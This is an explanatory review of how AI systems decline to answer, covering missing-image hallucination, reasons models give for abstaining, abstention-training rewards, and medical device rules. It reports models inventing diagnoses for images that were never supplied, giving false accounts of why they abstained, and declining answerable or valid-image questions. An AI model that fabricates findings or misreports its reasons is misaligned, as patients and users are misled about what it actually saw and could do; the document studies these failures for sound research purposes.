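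The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but overall the model reported a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the photograph was missing.

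A high benchmark score doesn't rule out this behaviour. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, the average ratio was between 70% and 80% for the four models they compared: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and the Pro versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Part of this is luck, since random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, giving a ratio of 31% for a model that scores 80% with images. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark, which luck can't explain, so the wording evidently gave away many of the answers.

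A simple check is to ask the same question with and without the image and compare the responses. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label responses that may not depend on the image, but treats the label as only indirect evidence. The two responses could match because the model ignored the image, or because the question had an obvious answer that the image confirmed.

Offering a way to decline doesn't fully solve the problem. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the pictures from some of their questions about hidden objects but kept "cannot determine" among the options. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it for only 49.3% of the questions that had been unanswerable even with the picture. That rose only slightly, to 56.0%, when the model was given the picture showing that the object was hidden.

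Developers also test for missing inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for tasks that need an unavailable tool, and the other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled blanks. On one of the sets, the model avoided inventing anything 84.8% of the time. This rate can't be compared directly with those from Asadi and colleagues, because the prompts are different and many of them don't involve images.

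Training can greatly reduce the problem for images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested ten models with blank images and with real images of the right kind but not the ones the questions were about. Before training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45.0% to 88.2% of these cases, depending on the model. After training that contrasted correct images with incorrect ones, the range fell to 2.9% to 18.1%. The models stopped answering this way for blank images, but they also declined some questions that came with valid images.

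The remaining failures involved the wrong images. In a hospital, the wrong image could be a sharp chest X-ray of another patient. A quality gate would also accept it, because the image itself is fine. Ordinary software can check whether a file is attached and whether the patient's details match, which may be safer than relying on the model to detect the problem.

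## Do models give the right reason for declining?

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (first posted 2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues tested how far a chatbot's explanation for saying "I don't know" can be trusted. They gave three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of computer-generated puzzles about nonsense facts, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions on average, although the answer key gave "true" or "false" for every one. Average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%.

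The researchers then asked each model to choose between two explanations for these abstentions. Either the question had been too difficult and the model had given up, or the information was insufficient to determine any answer. The models chose the second explanation for 94.6% to 100% of their abstentions, depending on the model and the dataset. According to the answer key, the information was sufficient every time. If users believed the models' explanation, they would look for more facts, when a second attempt or a better model would be more useful.

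One FLD puzzle asks whether "Kendra is presidential" follows from a list of facts. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts and correctly answered "true". With the option, it looked for a single fact that stated one of the links directly, found none and answered "Unknown". The list contained all the facts the model needed, but the model stopped before combining them.

This seems more like a mistaken conclusion than a false excuse. The prompt described the third option as "undetermined given the facts", so a model that chose "Unknown" had already answered that the facts were insufficient. It would have contradicted itself by then saying the task was too hard. A fairer test would offer both reasons from the start. It would also ask for a reason on questions that do lack the necessary facts, because a model that always says the facts are insufficient would be right about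 all of those.

In another experiment, Ling and colleagues did use questions that lacked the necessary facts, but they didn't ask the models for a reason. The models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of these questions and 34.5% of the answerable ones, so an "Unknown" answer is some evidence that facts are missing. How often it is correct depends on the mix of questions. About 71% of "Unknown" answers would be correct if half of all questions lacked the necessary facts, but only about 22% would be if one in ten did.

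The answer key is also open to dispute in at least one case. In one FOLIO question, Jack is "either a human or a phone", and other facts imply that he is human. "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is marked false in the key, which is correct only if Jack can't be both. If he could be, the facts would not settle the question and the model would be right to abstain.

The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with irrelevant words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. They argue from this that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But the instructions still mentioned that a conclusion could be undetermined, so the models could have inferred what the third option was for. One response included a note that "Cerulean" would be used "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

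### Could the models have answered?

Ling and colleagues make the stronger claim that the models abstained on questions they could answer. To test it, they removed the "Unknown" option and made each model choose between true and false. The models were right 66.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *α* of these questions and guesses the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

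*α* + (1 − *α*)/2,

which equals 0.661 when *α* is about 0.32. Out of every 100 abstentions, the model would know the answer to 32 and guess the other 68, getting 34 of those right by luck. The claim therefore fits about a third of the abstentions. For the other two thirds, the question was probably too difficult for the model, which is the explanation that the models almost never chose.

The share was about 67% in the best combination of model and dataset but only 5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where the forced answers were no better than chance. That combination also had the most abstentions, at 69.4% of questions. All three models abstained more often on FLD puzzles that needed more steps, so difficulty clearly contributed to their abstentions.

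Even 32% may overstate how often the models could already have answered correctly when they abstained. On their second attempt, the new prompt included an instruction to pay more attention and a strong hint that the facts were sufficient, namely that the question could be reasoned out. The researchers also used a separate program to check which answer the reasoning behind each abstention pointed to. It was the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%, which is indistinguishable from an even split, according to the paper's appendix.

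The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models. According to a late note in the paper, a partner company required the developers to run the models on its own computers, where the models performed very differently.

Ling and colleagues suggest that models give the wrong reason partly because of how they are trained. Training examples in which a model abstains end in "unknown" and earn the same reward whether the question has no answer or is too hard, so the reward doesn't teach the model to tell the two cases apart.

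### Training a model to give two different reasons

Peng and colleagues developed a training method, UnsolvableRL, that rewards the two kinds of abstention separately. Their dataset, UnsolvableQA, has 637 training problems and 899 test problems, about half of them without a solution. The instructions tell the model to finish with "unsolvable" if it believes that a problem has no solution, and with "Beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning and likely to be wrong. During training, the model makes 12 attempts at each problem and earns a reward for each attempt:

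| Model's output | Problem has a solution | Problem has no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1 | Not possible |
| Wrong solution | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | *λ*(*τ* − *β*) | *λ*(*τ* − *β*) |

In the last row, *β* is the share of the 12 attempts that were correct, *τ* is a target for that share, and *λ* is a fixed weight. If the target is 0.6 and the model got 3 of its 12 attempts right, it gains 0.35*λ* for admitting its limits. If it got 9 right, it loses 0.15*λ* for the same admission. The target starts at 0.4 and rises steadily towards 1 during training. If it stayed at 0.4, a model that had improved to get more than 40% of its attempts at a problem right would always be penalized for admitting that it might fail.

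The penalty of 0.5 is meant to stop the model from calling everything unsolvable. Suppose a weak model would solve 10% of solvable problems and assigns probability *p* to a given problem having no solution. Its expected reward is 0.1(1 − *p*) for attempting a solution and *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) for answering "unsolvable". Answering "unsolvable" has the higher expected reward when *p* is above 0.375. Without the penalty, that threshold would be about 0.09.

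The penalty helps, but a model may still do better by answering "unsolvable" when it thinks the problem probably has a solution. If the weak model thinks there is a 60% chance of a solution, it still scores higher by calling the problem unsolvable than by attempting it. A strong model that solves 90% of solvable problems should call a problem unsolvable only when *p*, the chance that it is unsolvable, exceeds 0.58. So between these two options, the weaker model has more incentive to answer "unsolvable", and the reward for "Beyond my capabilities" has to be high enough to make that the better choice.

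A harsher penalty did not help much. In short training runs, raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowered the detection of unsolvable problems from 75.8% to 69.4% and raised accuracy on solvable ones by less than a percentage point. The penalty also has to be combined with unsolvable training examples. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, trained with the penalty but only on solvable problems, detected just 4.2% of the unsolvable ones.

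These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after the full training:

| Task | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems detected | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from given numbers | 81.0% → 94.5% | 17.0% → 99.0% | 0% |
| Closed route through every point of a network | 37.5% → 41.1% | 57.0% → 94.5% | 26.8% |
| One-way route through every point | 37.0% → 55.0% | 56.5% → 96.5% | 19.0% |
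| Hitori (a number puzzle on a grid) | 34.5% → 63.5% | 6.5% → 94.5% | 2.3% |
| Easy mazes | 32.7% → 96.5% | 55.6% → 98.9% | 0% |
| Hard mazes | 13.3% → 65.8% | 64.5% → 89.0% | 0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 67.9% → 69.6% | 14.8% → 40.4% | 0% |
| Average | 43.4% → 69.4% | 38.8% → 87.5% | 6.9% |

Detection of unsolvable problems improved greatly on the puzzles but remained poor in competition mathematics. Much larger models also did poorly there. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the solvable competition problems but detected only 21.2% of the unsolvable ones.

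One of the problems, for example, asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, with an added condition on that number's remainder when divided by 7. The only candidate, 5694, breaks the added condition, so a model has to solve the original competition problem before it can detect the contradiction.

The gains carried over only partly to puzzles the model had not trained on. Detection rose from 69.0% to 87.0% on Zebra Logic, which involves deducing who owns what from clues, but reached only 15.8%, up from 0%, on sliding-tile puzzles.

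### Is "beyond my capabilities" accurate?

Peng and colleagues directly measure whether "unsolvable" is correct, but not whether "Beyond my capabilities" is. For the latter, they report only how often the model refused to answer, which presumably means how often it gave that output. Training raised this rate only slightly, from 5.9% to 6.9% of problems.

Their figures allow a partial check. On the closed-route task, the trained model correctly labelled 94.5% of the unsolvable problems, so it can have refused at most 5.5% of them. Its overall refusal rate was 26.8%, so it must have refused at least close to half of the solvable problems. It solved another 41.1% of those, so it gave few wrong answers. Its refusals were therefore mainly of solvable problems, as they should be. The figures don't show whether the model would have failed at those problems if it had tried. A forced second attempt,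 like the one in the "Unknown" study, could have tested that.

The model never refused a competition mathematics problem or a maze. It failed to solve about 30% of the solvable competition problems and 34% of the solvable hard mazes, each time giving a wrong solution or falsely claiming that the problem was unsolvable. A user of this model could give some weight to an answer of "unsolvable", but could not assume that the model was able to solve a problem just because it had not refused.

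### Conflicting or insufficient evidence

A model can also decline because the evidence conflicts or because there isn't enough of it. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that separates these reasons by having a model answer the same question from several angles. For example, a model asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is may answer "Quasimodo" from a literary angle and name a real person from a historical one. If the answers differ too much, the system declines because of conflict. If they agree on something like "I don't know", it declines because of insufficient knowledge. Otherwise, it combines the answers into one.

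The researchers checked the system's reasons for declining on AVeriTeC, a collection of claims labelled by human fact-checkers. Among the claims it correctly declined, the system gave the reason as insufficient evidence for 14.3% of those with conflicting evidence, and as conflicting evidence for 18.7% of those with insufficient evidence. These error rates are fairly low, but they exclude the unanswerable claims that the system answered. With GPT-4.1, the system correctly declined only 38.5% of unanswerable claims. If the same error rates apply to that model, it gave the right reason for about a third of all unanswerable claims.

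The fact-checkers' labels describe the evidence people could find, whereas the method examines what the model already knows. A model that has never learned about a well-documented event could therefore decline for "insufficiency". A search or a better model could help in that case, but neither would help with a claim that nobody has documented.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may reveal its limits even if the model doesn't report them. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of four open reasoning models just after they had read a mathematics problem and before they began to reason, and trained simple classifiers to predict from it whether the final answer would be right. The classifiers were correct 96.7% to 98.9% of the time on problems from four competitions, though there were only about 120 of these problems. On a larger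 collection of school-level problems, they were correct 70.1% to 89.0% of the time.

Other classifiers that used only the source of a problem, or features of its text such as length and notation, reached at most 71.6% on the competition problems, so the internal activity contains information beyond these clues. Zhang, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it may still partly reflect how difficult a problem is in general, rather than what this particular model can do. One test would be whether a classifier trained on one model's activity predicts that model's failures better than it predicts another model's.

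The models didn't use this information in their answers. When told they could say that a problem was beyond them, they said so for none of the problems they got wrong. The researchers then added a program that began the response with a statement that the problem was beyond the model's capability whenever the classifier predicted failure. The model went on to outline a possible approach. The stated reason was usually accurate, although it came from the classifier. The program gave it for at least 96.9% of the problems that the models would have got wrong and at most 4.0% of those they would have got right.

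All of these problems had solutions. A problem with a missing condition might also trigger a prediction of failure, and the program would then wrongly attribute the failure to the model. To avoid this, a system would need a second signal for whether the problem is solvable.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied such a signal in English, French and Greek, using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions with information removed or contradicted. A classifier predicted from a model's internal activity whether each problem was solvable. Another language model read the written reasoning and recorded whether it concluded that the problem was solvable. The researchers measured how often the classifier's prediction matched the written conclusion.

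The prompt's wording made a large difference. On unsolvable problems in English, Gemma-4-31B's internal signal and written verdict agreed 27.1% of the time when the prompt only asked for a solution, and 76.2% of the time when it also allowed the answer "unsolvable". For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose only from 40.0% to 51.0%. Offering a reason can therefore help a model give it when it is true, but in the "Unknown" study a similar option also led to many false claims. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues saw some false claims too. When the prompt allowed models to decline, the Gemma and Qwen models wrongly declined more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

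The paper's title refers to a contrast between languages. Qwen3-4B solved 52.1% of the solvable problems in English and 43.5% in Greek, but across all problems and prompts its verdict matched the internal signal 69.1% of the time in English and 72.8% in Greek. The gap is small, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. The comparison also treats the classifier's prediction as the model's belief, so some disagreements may be the classifier's mistakes.

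### Why model limitation is hard to label

More research measures whether models recognise unsolvable problems than whether they recognise their own limits, partly because unsolvable problems are easier to label. A search program can prove that a maze has no route, and that label is correct for every model. The label "beyond this model's capabilities" may become false once the model is trained further. Qwen3-4B solved 13.3% of the solvable hard mazes before its training and 65.8% of the same mazes afterwards, so the label had become false for about half of them.

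A fixed benchmark can record which problems have solutions, but not which of them a given model will fail to solve. Testers have to run each model first and label the problems by whether it solves them. These labels depend on how many attempts testers allow, how long the model may reason and which tools it can use. If a model solves a problem in 3 of 12 attempts, testers who allow only one attempt could label the problem as either within the model's ability or beyond it. Even with 12 attempts, they have to choose the success rate at which a problem counts as within the model's ability.

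True/false questions make some hard cases look easy, because a model that knows nothing can guess about half the answers correctly. Questions that require a written answer reduce this problem.

Common benchmarks do little to encourage improvement. Ravikumar points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) that a random guess on a four-option question scores a quarter of a point on average, while declining scores nothing. Ravikumar proposes scoring abstentions separately from wrong answers. That would give models credit for declining at the right time, but they would get the same credit whether or not they gave the right reason.

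A full test would start with questions that have known answers and copies of those questions that lack a necessary fact. Testers would first run the model several times on the complete questions, without letting it decline, to find out which ones it can reliably answer. They would have to repeat this step after every update to the model. In a separate run, they would let it decline with either "information is missing" or "this is too difficult for me" as the reason, then check that reason against whether the question lacked a fact or was one the model couldn't reliably answer. None of the studies above combines all of these steps.

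## Does telling people the reason lead to better decisions?

A stated reason is useful if it leads someone to a better next step and saves more than wrong reasons waste. Suppose a retinal screening program declines 100 patients, 60 because their photographs are blurred and 40 because they are hard cases. Referring a patient to a specialist costs 10 units and always settles the case. A retake costs 5 units, succeeds for 80% of the blurred photographs and never settles a hard case. If the retake fails, the clinic refers the patient.

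Referring everyone costs 1,000. Retaking every photograph costs 500, and referring the 12 blurred and 40 hard cases that the retake doesn't fix brings the total to 1,020. If the program gives the correct reason each time, the clinic retakes only the blurred photographs. It then pays 300 for the retakes, 120 to refer the 12 cases whose retakes fail, and 400 to refer the 40 hard cases, for a total of 820.

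Wrong reasons reduce this saving. A blurred photograph costs an average of 7 if the clinic retakes it and 10 if it refers the patient immediately. A hard case costs 10 with an immediate referral and 15 with a pointless retake first. If the program gives the right reason for a share *a* of each group, and the clinic always acts on it, the total cost is

60(10 − 3*a*) + 40(15 − 5*a*) = 1,200 − 380*a*.

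This is below 1,000 once *a* exceeds about 53%. That threshold is low, but the formula assumes that the program is equally accurate for both groups. A program that always gave blur as the reason would be right for 60% of these patients, yet the clinic would retake every photograph and pay 1,020. The chatbots that attributed nearly all their abstentions to missing information would have the same problem.

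### When a retake is cheap

If a retake costs 1 instead of 5, the total becomes 1,040 − 460*a*, and the best policy when no reasons are given is to retake every photograph.

| | Retake costs 5 | Retake costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Retake everyone | 1,020 | 620 |
| Follow correct reasons | 820 | 580 |
| Saving over the best policy without reasons | 180 | 40 |
| Accuracy at which reasons start to help | 53% | 91% |

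Correct reasons now save only 40, because they prevent just 40 retakes at a cost of 1 each. A wrong reason can still be expensive. Calling a blurred photograph a hard case leads to a referral, which costs 10, when a retake would have cost 3 on average.

If a retake costs *r* and the chance that the problem is blur is *q*, a retake is the cheaper first step when *q* is greater than *r*/8. At a cost of 5, the threshold is 62.5%. The share of patients with blurred photographs is just below that, at 60%, so the two remedies are almost equally good on average, and even a weak hint can improve the choice. At a cost of 1, the threshold is 12.5%, so the clinic should skip the retake only if it is at least 87.5% sure that the case is hard.

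Giving a reason therefore helps most when the wrong remedy has serious consequences. It should help more with X-rays than with retinal photographs, because retaking an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. However, the example doesn't account for missed disease, and it assumes that staff always act on the stated reason.

### How people respond when a model defers

Experiments have mostly tested a notice that the model declined, without a reason. In an early one, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred to humans, 20 under each of four conditions. These are the shares they judged correctly:

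| | Without the model's prediction | With the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without a notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| With a notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because people concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult. The prediction lowered accuracy because it misled people when it was wrong. On photographs the model misjudged, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

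Some animals in this kind of photograph are camouflaged, and others are partly outside the frame. The notice didn't distinguish between problems like these, but the participants couldn't have requested another photograph anyway.

A misunderstood notice may do more harm when the reader is a doctor, who can order another test. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have several of these or none. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. In the six AI cases, 125 clinicians saw a prediction for every condition. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions the researchers had marked as potentially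 harmful. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

The results below are for the conditions with potentially harmful predictions. Unnecessary treatment is the share of absent conditions that clinicians treated, and missed treatment is the share of present conditions that they left untreated.

| | Correct decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
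| AI shows every prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferring brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI but did not reduce missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in this group had confirmed beforehand that they understood it was not. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the experienced group also included more physicians. Clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference from that baseline.

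The researchers deliberately left out the reason for deferring. A message such as "the X-ray is too poor to assess for heart failure" might be harder to mistake for "no heart failure", but the study didn't test this.

### Do clinicians want to know the source of uncertainty?

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians to imagine that an AI agent had passed a prescription to them because its confidence was low. In one scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any of them, which is a case of inherent ambiguity. In the other, the training data contained few patients like this one, which is a model limitation. The clinicians chose what they would want to see in each scenario:

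| Preferred display | Several defensible drugs | Patient rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

This large shift makes sense, because a model's ranking of the drugs may be informative if the model was trained on data from many similar patients, but has little basis if the patient is unlike those in the training data. Of the clinicians, 59.8% said the scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, while 22.7% would have reviewed both in the same way.

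These are preferences, and the clinicians might have behaved differently with a real patient. The survey also presented the two scenarios together and asked whether they were "meaningfully different", which may have encouraged respondents to say yes. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. Neither scenario involved an inadequate input, although one clinician pointed out in a comment that medical records are often incomplete or out of date. In that situation, the clinician would want to know which record was missing.

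### "Did not hear" and "cannot help"

A voice assistant can fail because it didn't hear the request properly or because it doesn't offer what the user wants. Repeating the request may help with the first problem but won't help with the second.

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) measured the benefit of matching the remedy to the cause of the failure. They had 46 people use a telephone system for booking conference rooms. When the system could not interpret a request, it could respond in ten ways, such as asking the caller to repeat it, suggesting what to say or moving on to another question. The system chose at random for one group of callers, while for the other a researcher listened to the call and chose within a second or two. The researcher could tell whether a slamming door had drowned out the request or the caller had used a phrase the system didn't recognize,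 such as "erase reservation" instead of "cancel reservation".

Asking the caller to repeat the request worked 53.0% of the time when the researcher chose the response and 33.7% of the time when the system chose at random. None of the other nine responses improved significantly. Non-native speakers of English completed 57.4% of their tasks with the researcher's help and 31.6% without it, while native speakers completed 85.2% in both groups. There were only 12 non-native speakers. The researcher could also hear words that the software had missed, so an automatic system would probably gain less.

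The callers in this experiment benefited without learning why the system had failed. A diagnosis can therefore be useful even if the user never sees it, as long as the system can apply the right remedy itself. A retinal camera could retake a picture automatically, but a person would still have to widen the patient's pupils.

Studies of what users think of error messages provide weaker evidence about decisions. *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures* (Goetsu and Sakai, 2020) tested a voice-operated calendar on 30 people. Users seemed to tolerate a failure better if they thought the system had misheard them than if they could not tell what had gone wrong. They saw no reason for the failure in 68.8% of the cases where the calendar had misclassified what they wanted.

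*Exploring the Impact of Error Feedback Methods on User Experience* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a smart speaker's error messages on 20 users. When a command failed, half preferred an explanation to a request to repeat the command or a humorous reply. But each message followed a different task, so the preferences may reflect the tasks as much as the messages. For example, the speaker asked users to speak more clearly after they requested a song, but told them it didn't support the feature after they requested the weather.

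Users may not learn from experience how to deal with these failures. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a study in people's homes, found no clear improvement over four weeks in how often participants resolved errors.

Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) say in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* that generic messages are still common. They classified 3,030 different utterances that a smartwatch health assistant had failed to interpret. Most of the assistant's users were between 60 and 90 years old.

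| What the assistant had picked up | Share | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or noise not meant for it | 70.6% | Stay silent |
| A clear request that it supports | 24.1% | Recover the request and carry it out |
| A clear request that it doesn't support | 3.4% | Explain the limitation |
| An unclear request or several at once | 1.9% | Ask for clarification |

"Please rephrase that" would be a poor response to most of these. The best classifier separated intended from unintended speech with 91.3% accuracy. Schneider and colleagues tested whether software could choose the right category, but not whether users then got what they wanted.

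### Helping a robot that has stopped

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested whether an explanation helps people choose a remedy. They showed 70 non-experts simulations of a robot that had failed to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a table to a kitchen counter. Each failure had one of six possible causes, and each cause had one correct fix. One group received no explanation. Another read only what had failed, for example "Robot could not find the object", and a third also read the cause, "because the object is hidden from view". Two other groups each received one of these two types of explanation plus the robot's last successful step.

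Das and colleagues compared each person's score with their score in an earlier round without explanations. People who were told the cause improved more at choosing the fix than people who received no explanation (p = 0.007). The published statistics imply a large difference, about one standard deviation. People who were told the cause also improved more at identifying it than people who were told only what had failed, but the paper doesn't report a significant advantage over that group in choosing the fix. The comparison with that group is more relevant to a medical program, because "no result" already tells the user what failed.

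The fullest explanation significantly improved people's choice of fix for internal faults, such as software problems, but not for obstacles they could see in the pictures. The groups were small, so this difference is only suggestive. If it holds for medical images, telling a nurse that a case is hard may be more useful than saying the image is blurred, since the nurse can see blur without being told, but not that the training data lacked a particular disease.

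Explanations written by a program may also help. Das and colleagues trained ten versions of such a program, and their explanations were right 82% of the time on average. In a second study with 41 people, the best version's explanations helped about as much as the researchers' own, though a study this small could miss a modest difference.

### An experiment that would test the two reasons

None of these studies compares a bare "no result" with a stated reason on a mixture of inadequate inputs and hard cases. A direct test could use retinal photographs that a program had declined. For each one, researchers would need a retake and a diagnosis from a full eye examination, so that they knew which remedy would have worked. They could then randomly assign screening nurses to four groups:

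- "no result" alone
- "no result" with the correct reason
- "no result" with a reason that is wrong for a quarter of the photographs
- an instruction to retake or refer, without a reason

The nurses would choose between a retake and a referral, and the researchers would record the cost, the delay and any missed disease. Half of the nurses in each group would work with quick retakes and half with slow ones. If the costs matched the invented example and nurses followed every reason, reasons that were right 75% of the time would lower the total from 1,000 to 915 when a retake costs 5, but raise it from 620 to 695 when a retake costs 1. Nurses might do better if they noticed when a photograph described as blurred was actually sharp. Correct reasons would save less than in the example if nurses could recognise most of the blurred photographs without help.

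Comparing the second and fourth groups would show whether nurses need the reason or only the remedy. Asking them why they made each choice would also help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes such a question in a fact-checking experiment. Participants who decide to do more research instead of using the AI's verdict can say that the AI is incorrect, that they need more information, or that they have another reason. In the screening experiment, a similar question could show whether a nurse who ordered a retake thought the photograph was inadequate or was just following the program.

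## Should AI systems have to state the reason?

US mammography rules require a radiologist who can't make a final assessment to state why. No comparable rule covers programs that read retinal photographs, although their manufacturers have several duties concerning image quality.

### US rules for retinal software

The FDA created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device" when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* gives the current rule, section 886.1100, which includes these requirements:

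- The software documentation must describe how the camera affects performance and set minimum specifications.
- Clinical data must show how much the results vary with the user and the camera.
- The manufacturer must provide "a training program with instructions on how to acquire and process quality images" and test its effect on users.
- The labelling must include "a description of how to obtain quality images" and "warnings regarding image acquisition factors that affect image quality".

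The manufacturer must also explain in the labelling "what the device outputs to the user" and summarise the clinical performance for each output. If a program can report "insufficient quality", the labelling therefore has to describe that output. But the rule doesn't require a program to have such an output or to explain why a particular patient received it.

The authorised programs do more than this minimum. IDx-DR reports "insufficient quality" when it can't give a disease result. It also gives the operator feedback if the cause was poor image quality or a mistake in the photography protocol, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, can label an eye ungradable. Innolitics' *EyeArt* describes similar feedback when image quality is poor or a required photograph is missing. These reasons all concern the input,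 and neither summary describes an output for a case that is too hard.

The warnings for IDx-DR also tell clinics to retest or refer a patient immediately if the patient gets no result. If the patient has already had eye drops, the clinic should refer them, because they may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as a cataract. Before the drops, the clinic can choose whether to retest or refer.

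### The EU AI Act and newer FDA documents

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must also receive instructions that cover the system's accuracy, robustness and limitations. The aim is for deployers to understand how a system works and its strengths and limitations, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*.

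A hospital could argue that a bare "no result" breaches Article 13, because a nurse who can't tell whether to retake a photograph can't use the output appropriately. The manufacturer could reply that its instructions tell clinics to refer every such patient. The manufacturer probably has the better argument, since the article requires only "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" and doesn't mention abstention.

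Article 86 comes closer to giving a right to a reason. People affected by certain high-risk systems, such as loan applicants, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision. The explanation could reveal that the system declined to assess them. However, the right applies only when a decision has significant effects, and it doesn't cover medical devices.

Article 13 doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, including the rules on medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. The Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, but Raposo (2026), in *A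 Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that they are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time.

The FDA's more general guidance doesn't require a reason for each abstention either. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get advance authorisation for planned changes to AI software. Such changes could affect abstention indirectly, since software with a stricter quality threshold would turn away more patients. In January 2025, the FDA also issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. The agency now plans to finalise that draft and to draft advice on generative AI during the 2027 fiscal year, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

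The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) gives an early idea of what the advice on generative AI might contain, though it is neither draft nor final guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten abilities that developers might have to test. One is recognising when to defer to a clinician, and another is gathering information, including by asking follow-up questions. Refusing too often would count as a failure. A device that passed tests of both abilities would probably be good at recognising hard cases and missing information, but it wouldn't have to tell the user which had made it decline.

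### Fields for recording a reason

Hospitals already have data standards that could record a program's reason for declining. DICOM, the standard for medical images, has a report format for computer-aided detection in which each analysis can be marked "succeeded", "partially succeeded", "failed" or "not attempted". "Failed" could mean that the image was unreadable or that the software crashed. A program that finishes analysing a sharp photograph without reaching a confident answer could still report "succeeded".

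FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, has a field called "dataAbsentReason" for recording why an observation has no value. Its standard codes include "error", "not performed", "unsupported" and "unknown", but none specifically for a poor image or a hard case. Developers can add codes where no standard one fits, so a manufacturer could record both reasons today. But a hospital using two manufacturers' programs might then have two incompatible sets of codes.

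FHIR handles inadequate laboratory samples better than inadequate images. A specimen can have the status "unsatisfactory", which means that it has a quality problem such as contamination. Release 5 of the standard has no equivalent status for an imaging study, so a hospital has no standard way to record that a photograph is blurred.

### What developers ask of chatbots

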